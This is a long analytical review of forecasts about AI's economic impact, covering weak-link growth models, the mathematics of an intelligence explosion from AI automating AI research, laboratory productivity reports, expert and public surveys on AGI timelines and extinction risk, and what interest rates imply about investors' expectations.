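Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some kinds of work for at least several decades, such as helping someone with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If machines never learned 5% of tasks, output would still rise a great deal as they took over the other 95%. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, about 0.5% a year.

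Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the dates. The blogger expects that by about 2030 general-purpose robots will work about as well as a typical person, so AI will outdo people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Growth would reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast case. The blogger thinks that nearly all of the disagreement comes from when such robots arrive, and that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

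That diagnosis seems right, but the evidence for 2030 is weak. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's time horizons and assumes the same trend applies to physical work. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, where an AI can make thousands of quick, low-risk attempts. A robot learning to rewire old houses would get far fewer attempts, and its mistakes could start fires. The blogger says ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle, but even after solving it, companies would still have to build the robots in very large numbers.

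Some of the remaining tasks may also not be essential in the way the model requires. Building a power station doesn't depend on professional sport, for example. Bayesian Investor argues that any work still beyond machines would not be needed to expand Elon Musk's businesses. Robots could then build more robots and power stations very quickly, even if families still wanted human teachers and nurses. Manufactured goods would become so cheap that people would spend most of their income on human services. Statisticians weight each kind of product by how much people spend on it, so they could record fairly slow growth while factories produced more than anyone wanted.

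Full automation would not remove every weak link. The model of Jones and Tonetti includes machines, workers and ideas but no land, energy or minerals, so nothing in it limits output once machines can do every task. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the main limits after 2030. Growth of 30% a year for ten years would multiply output almost fourteenfold, and energy demand would grow by the same factor if energy use per unit of output stayed the same.

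## Whether AI that improves AI would accelerate without limit

In the models of Jones and Tonetti, economy-wide growth can explode only after machines do nearly all work, including physical work. An intelligence explosion might come sooner. AI research happens mostly on computers, so AI could speed up its own improvement years before robots can do physical jobs such as rewiring a house. How far this acceleration would go depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before.

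### Good's argument and the missing premise

I. J. Good's only premise was that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could also design better machines. He added that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

That last step does not follow without a further premise about the size of each improvement. Suppose an AI designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

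In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a 10% improvement leads to another of at least 10%, and after fifty rounds the AI is more than a hundred times as capable as it was at the start. Chalmers thought this was the most promising premise for critics of his argument to attack. He defended it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considered the difference in their design abilities fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

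Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Turing worked at the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. One early success is therefore little evidence of whether the thesis would hold through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example is about design skill, which is not the same as intelligence.

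### The condition in mathematical form

Economists describe research with a formula that makes the missing premise precise:

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^φ

A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects the next step, and it is negative if improvements keep getting harder to find.

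If AI does all the research and research effort grows in proportion to its ability, A can stand in for R:

dA/dt = k × A^(λ+φ)

When λ+φ is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a finite date. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, the AI keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Chalmers's argument requires λ+φ to be at least 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which λ is 1.40 and φ is −0.01, so their sum is 1.39. The values of λ and φ are averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as better software now takes to double the efficiency of AI training. The table compares this case with exponential growth and with a case in which growth fades, where λ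 is 0.7 and φ is 0.

| Doubling of A | λ+φ = 1.39 | λ+φ = 1 | λ+φ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 24 months |
| First nine together | 17 months | 3.4 years | 8.9 years |

In the first case, progress is more than ten times as fast after 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The formula then predicts infinitely many further doublings in less than two months, and by the end of that time it clearly no longer describes reality.

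The data do not show which column is right. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are above the threshold in all three areas, but in two of them the 90% range extends below it. The λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, and economists usually assume that λ is no higher than 1. If λ were 1 and its ratio to 1−φ stayed the same, the sum would fall to 1.28 and the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

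Chan and colleagues give reasons why the estimates could be wrong in either direction. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have needed bigger computers. But most of the estimates leave out important improvements made after a model's initial training.

It is also unclear what A should measure. If it measures efficiency, the assumption that effort rises with A is reasonable, because an AI that needs half the computing power can run in twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI could do expert work at today's running costs. However, Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this would be an explosion of labour, in which the number of researchers keeps growing but they get no smarter.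 Smarter AI could make the explosion larger, but nobody knows how to measure intelligence well enough to include it in the formula.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and software cannot create more chips. Suppose research effort depends equally on the AI researchers and on the computing power available for experiments, E:

R = √(A × E)

If E stays fixed, doubling the AI's ability raises research effort by only 41%. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and φ, the exponent on A falls from 1.39 to 0.69, so growth slows instead of running away. Growth would run away only if the researchers' weight in this formula were above about 72%, rather than 50%. If extra researchers could not make up for a lack of computers at all, the exponent would fall to −0.01, and the AI would improve by about the same absolute amount each month.

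Nobody has measured these weights well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies spend efficiently, spending shares are a rough guide to the weights, and a third is far below 72%. A direct attempt to measure how well researchers can replace computing power was inconclusive.

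Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which would help if small experiments were enough. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can often predict the results of a large run from small ones, but some methods are much more useful at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps relatively little in small models.

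### Why delays rule out infinity

The formula also assumes continuous improvement, but a real AI has to finish training, which can take three months or more, before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that a fixed delay makes it impossible to reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to produce a successor, whose ability equals the current generation's ability plus its square. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after 15 months. If AI improved continuously at the same rate instead of every three months, its ability would reach infinity in three months. To reach infinity in a finite time despite the delays, each generation would have to take less time than the last. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers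 they run on and can therefore achieve the next doubling in half the time.

Ord thinks training times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero, which makes a singularity in the strict mathematical sense improbable. He doubts that anyone in the field expects one. But AI ability could still grow faster than any exponential curve for a while.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which AI becomes as far superior to people as people are to mice. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because accelerating growth usually levels off. In a famous 1960 model, the world's population reached infinity in 2026. By 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

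Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014 only because companies increased their research effort eighteenfold. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it.

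He is right about the difficulty, but the formula already accounts for it. Chips doubled in capacity roughly every two years, or about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. If each doubling had itself increased research effort by more than 14%, chips would have improved at an accelerating rate. A runaway is therefore possible even if ideas become much harder to find. However, the chip figures include spending on equipment as well as researchers, so they make the condition look easier to meet than it would be for AI labour alone.

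Thorstad's objection about intelligence is harder to answer. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times from 1972 to 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. If AI's research ability grows that slowly too, effort will not keep up with A.

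One reply is that greater efficiency still increases the number of AI researchers, even if each is no cleverer than before. Another is that whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither reply proves that research ability grows in proportion to computing power, and Thorstad can fairly say that the burden of proof is still on those who think it does.

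He also worries about bottlenecks in the research process. Eliminating nine-tenths of a program's running time makes the program only ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect a similar effect to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own training that are easy to test and then stalls on the rest. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

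Thorstad's last objection is that resources and physical laws will eventually stop AI from improving itself any further. Chan and colleagues agree, as does Ord, so the disagreement is over how much AI could improve before then. In a podcast interview, *Into AI Safety's Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he complains that people retreat to weaker claims when challenged. Chan and colleagues do defend a weaker claim than the one he attacks, that years of progress might happen in months. But a tenfold speedup would matter even if it lasted only a year or two, and most of his case against superhuman minds does not apply to it.

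### Several feedback loops together

A software feedback loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth by itself might still do so with help from other feedback loops. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the conditions in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper that Cunningham and colleagues build on. In their model, progress in one field speeds up research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research and computers.

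Suppose a 1% improvement in software increases monthly progress by 0.6% in both software and chips, and a 1% improvement in chips does the same. Growth in either field alone would fade, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, monthly progress in each rises by 1.2%, so growth accelerates. For larger networks, Davidson and his co-authors put these effects in a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the network feeds back into itself, is above 1.

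Chan and colleagues find that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks stay hard to automate. Automating hardware research makes an eventual explosion more likely, but not a sudden one, because a chip factory takes years to build, while a new AI model can be used almost immediately.

### Estimates for 2026

Fast progress alone does not show that the feedback is strong enough, because companies are also spending more on chips and staff every year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that AI can improve rapidly without amplifying its own progress, and that the amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

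Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of where AI stands using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Gaining one point requires software to become about 15% more efficient, and they assume that research effort must grow by about 15% with each such gain to keep progress from slowing. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

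Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when tests had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required them to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be strengthening.

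The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it rises tenfold. At that rate, with the same research effort, the threshold would be about 7%, and the 9% figure would exceed it. However, they think the staff's fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain were 1.4 to 2 times, as technical workers reported in a METR survey, the 9% would fall to 2 to 4% a point. The fourfold estimate also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

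Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), call the estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Most of the other evidence comes from the companies, as reported by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
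| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| How often AI beat human researchers at research decisions | From 50% for 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing spent on running coding AI | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI |

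These figures show that AI is taking over a rapidly growing share of the work, but they are much weaker evidence about the pace of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. The METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic judged that research there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, but that was only one company. Naam is more sceptical, and thinks OpenAI's data on its own tasks show real research lagging well behind the test scores.

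OpenAI's 100-fold increase could even be evidence against an explosion. It means that research effort has been growing much faster than before, so if software progress has not sped up to match, each unit of effort is now achieving less.

The laboratories decide what to measure and publish, and they have reasons to impress investors and recruits. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements, and some of the most useful numbers are missing. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of their research budgets the companies spend on running AI researchers, one of the figures needed to estimate how strong the feedback is.

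### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Some extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. They want governments to get better information from the companies and to prepare ways to slow the process.

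The claim deserves attention because scientists at rival companies and prominent critics of the industry all signed it, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Korinek, who signed this paper, also wrote the one on feedback loops with Halperin, who co-wrote the paper with Cunningham. All three papers use similar formulas, and the main calculation in the September paper uses Ho and Whitfill's uncertain estimates.

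An acceleration could also be real without delivering most of what people hope for from AI. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. An AI that gets better at shortening its own training does not automatically get better at medicine. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology may have to wait for slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. The need for laboratory results could therefore delay the cures Amodei describes, even during an explosion in AI research.

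## What experts, the public and investors expect

The scientists who signed the September paper were already concerned about an intelligence explosion. Surveys reach a wider range of people, though those who reply may still be unusual. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey so far on AI and the American economy. It included forecasts from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

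### Three scenarios for 2030

Participants answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour, so they probably thought harder than people do in an ordinary poll. But Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3% finished. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates.

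Each participant read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and estimated how likely each was to be the closest match.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
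| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people can. The scenarios left out adoption, so participants had to judge how quickly firms would use such systems. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public 18.1%.

Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge closest to reality, so the 14% is not the chance that everything in the rapid scenario comes true. The slow scenario is also fairly ambitious, but someone who expected AI to stall completely had no better option.

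### Faster growth, but no explosion

The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2050. In each cell, the number before the arrow is the group's overall forecast, and the number after it is the forecast if the rapid scenario happens. "AI experts" combines the company employees and policy researchers.

| Group | Yearly economic growth | Adults working or looking for work | Wealth held by the richest 10% |
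|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% → 3.5% | 58.3% → 55.0% | 75% → 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% → 5.3% | 60.0% → 54.0% | 75% → 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% → 4.0% | 58.2% → 54.6% | 74.5% → 75% |
| Public | 2.8% → 4.5% | 60.0% → 57.7% | 75% → 80% |
| Recent level | 2.4% | 62.6% | 71.2% |

On the economists' forecasts, an extra percentage point of growth in the rapid scenario would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than they expect overall. But even the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% growth is far below the 30% that defines explosive growth, and only about half of what Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation reaches by 2040.

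The share of adults in the labour force is expected to fall partly because the population is ageing, not only because of AI. The economists expected 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 in the slow scenario, where AI should displace few workers, and 55.0% in the rapid scenario. With about 270 million American adults, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

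Most of these people would apparently leave the workforce, since the economists expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario. They also expected median household income, adjusted for inflation, to rise from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050. Yet they forecast that Americans' average life satisfaction would fall from 6.7 out of 10 in 2024 to 6.5.

Economists expect much better AI but almost the same economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper for general readers, lists their reasons. Many pointed out that productivity gains came decades after electricity and personal computers arrived. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power stations. Some doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

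The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all these obstacles. A few thought the American economy might change so much that GDP would no longer be a useful measure.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have pulled forecasts towards historical values by displaying past data prominently on screen. The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7% a year.

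### What the economists disagree about

Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about how AI with a given set of capabilities will affect the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mainly about capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly traces many disputes about jobs to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people. Karger and colleagues concluded instead that the disagreement was mainly about AI's effects.

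Their method starts from a standard result in statistics:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Y is the outcome, such as growth, and S is the scenario. E is an average, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The first term on the right measures how much growth varies within a scenario, and the second measures how much average growth differs between scenarios. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, then split each term into forecasters' own uncertainty and the disagreement among them.

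| Economists' forecast | Own uncertainty, within a scenario | Disagreement, within a scenario | Own uncertainty, between scenarios | Disagreement, between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour force share, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

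Most of the spread comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. Almost all the rest comes from disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario, and almost none from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

The raw forecasts explain why. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7% or less. The economists' median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.6% in the moderate scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one. Moving 13 percentage points of probability from the moderate scenario to the rapid one would therefore raise a sceptic's overall growth forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points. By contrast, when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

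The finding also depends on how much growth the economists expect from rapid progress. If they had expected growth of 30%, the same shift in probability would have raised the forecast by more than 3.5 points, and the timing of AI would have mattered a great deal. The result therefore describes a disagreement among economists who mostly expect modest effects. It does not show that they would still disagree with AI company executives if both groups expected the same AI.

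Some of the disagreement within scenarios may also be about AI rather than economics. Each scenario combined office work with robotics, and participants who departed from the descriptions usually imagined better software and worse robots. An economist who imagined worse robots would forecast less growth, and under this method the lower forecast would be counted as a view about economics. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small because participants' written reasons suggest that they mostly understood the scenarios in the same way.

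A later survey supports them. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a large group that the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month, gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than Karger's participants had, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

### Dates for AGI

Panel members also forecast when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers they gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, released its fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of that survey, reports that AI Impacts invited about 19,900 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies. Metaculus, a website where anyone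 can forecast, updates its figures continuously.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Date of answers | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | AI outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | Spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | The same | Spring 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
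| AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a Turing test, reads and does maths well, and plays a difficult video game | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system passes a harder Turing test, answers expert questions, programs, and assembles a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |

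The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than its overall forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, a 50% chance that they would agree by 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

The AI researchers' two dates are 56 years apart, although a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants get different versions of the question, so few people contradict themselves directly. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. People may picture a list of tasks when asked about tasks, and a working hospital or school when asked about jobs.

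The forecast date for tasks has quickly moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts based on criteria like Metaculus's have fallen from about 50 years away to about five. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that every group of experts it looked at has shortened its estimates, but that none of the estimates seems especially reliable.

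Some of the experts' forecasts already look slow. The panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the best models' 80% horizon is still about a quarter of their 50% horizon, METR's November results mean the 80% horizon has already passed eight hours.

The forecasts from *AI 2027* are much earlier and change more often. At the end of December 2025, the model behind them put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,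 all expected stronger AI in 2027, which a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. thezvi puts the chance of such AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that people are starting to treat a possibility as the expected outcome.

Where researchers work also matters. AI Impacts thinks its sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. Company researchers see unpublished results, but they also earn more if AI succeeds, and the interviews cannot show which explains the difference.

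### From extremely good to extremely bad

AI Impacts also asks researchers to suppose that machines eventually outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, good on balance, neutral, bad on balance and extremely bad. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median researcher gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A quarter of researchers gave it 0%, and almost half gave it at least 10%.

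Many researchers in the 2023 survey were both hopeful and worried, so dividing them into optimists and pessimists hides much of what they believe. While 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

In answer to a more direct question, researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey. The average was higher, at 18%, because some researchers gave very large numbers. Individual estimates in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

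Small changes in wording affect the answers. AI Impacts asks the question in three forms, and in 2023 the share of researchers who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% across them. The choice of respondents can make an even bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

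Expert forecasts also depend on definitions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did a million deaths, so a reader who pictures only the deaths will think the result is much more alarming than it is.

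More researchers worry about less dramatic harms. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more often about misinformation.

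The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. About a third preferred faster development over the next five years, another third preferred slower, and most of the rest were content with the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted in two years, but the difference could also arise because the surveys had different respondents.

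### A doubter's reasons

Percentages give little insight into why people hold these views. In November 2023, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future centre asked people it considered technology experts how AI would have changed life by 2040, and published more than 150 of their essays. The centre chose whom to ask, and those people chose whether to write, so the number of essays on each side does not show how common a view is.

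One contributor doubted that AI would deliver what its makers promised. Researchers had tried and failed for decades to build machines with general intelligence, and the contributor thought the latest attempt relied on brute force, using huge datasets and assuming that computing power would keep growing. Each system seemed good at only a few kinds of task. The contributor also thought companies had rushed products to market to beat rivals, and was not confident that values beyond efficiency, novelty and profit would prevail by 2040.

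The argument about narrow systems has weakened since 2023, as Hayes-Roth's similar one did. The other objection applies however capable AI becomes. If companies build whatever is most profitable, AI could pass the tests of ability, adoption and output and still leave most people no better off. The forecasters in Karger's survey who expected very fast growth based their optimism on scientific breakthroughs, but these would resolve this objection only if the benefits reached ordinary people.

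### Hopes and fears of the public

The public is less hopeful about AI than the experts. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of adults. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a similar question in 2026, 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the members of the public expected a positive effect. Pew's 17% is probably closer to general public opinion, because the panel's members of the public answer questions about AI regularly and may be more interested in it than most people.

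Attitudes to AI vary widely between countries. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, but only 16% of South Koreans were. The question was about everyday AI, so the answers don't show what people think of superintelligence.

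Some American polls find strong support for restraint. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 83% wanted to regulate AI or slow its development. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and combining the two options makes agreement easier, since a person may want safety rules without wanting slower progress.

Many people seem to fear or dislike what AI will do, even though they expect it to advance less than experts do. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

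About two-thirds of both the experts and the public on the panel expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of the superforecasters. Experts and the public disagreed more about whether AI would help people become better at making difficult decisions, which 58% of experts expected, compared with 37% of the public.

Economists and the public also differ on some remedies. In Karger's survey, 72% of economists supported retraining for workers whose jobs AI threatens, and so did most of the public. But only 14% of economists supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 57% of the public. The two groups' economic forecasts were much closer, so they seem to disagree mostly about what governments should do, or how well they can do it.

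### What interest rates imply

Investors reveal some of their expectations when they trade, and lose money if they are wrong. Share prices and the huge sums going into data centres show that many expect AI companies to earn large profits. Long-term interest rates should reflect expectations for the whole economy.

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that both explosive growth and extinction should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have no use for savings. In either case, borrowers must offer more to persuade them to lend. A simple version of the relationship is:

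r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, and g is expected growth in spending per person. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the real rate is about 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, the rate would be about 31%.

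Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that long-term real interest rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. Rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that investors did not expect such an upheaval soon.

However, low rates are much better evidence against near-certainty than against a modest chance. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will be 30% a year for the next ten years, and otherwise expect 2%. With the same ρ and γ, the ten-year rate rises by only about one percentage point. People would hardly value an extra dollar if they became that rich, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on the 90% chance of 2% growth. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years also adds about one point. If the same risk is spread over fifty years, it adds only 0.2 points, which a change in government borrowing could easily hide. Investors could therefore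 share the median AI researcher's view of extinction without it being visible in bond prices.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by studying bond markets around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), they report that long-term interest rates on US government and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If each release had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, rates should have risen. In a simple economic model, the fall means investors either expected less growth than before or thought extreme outcomes less likely.

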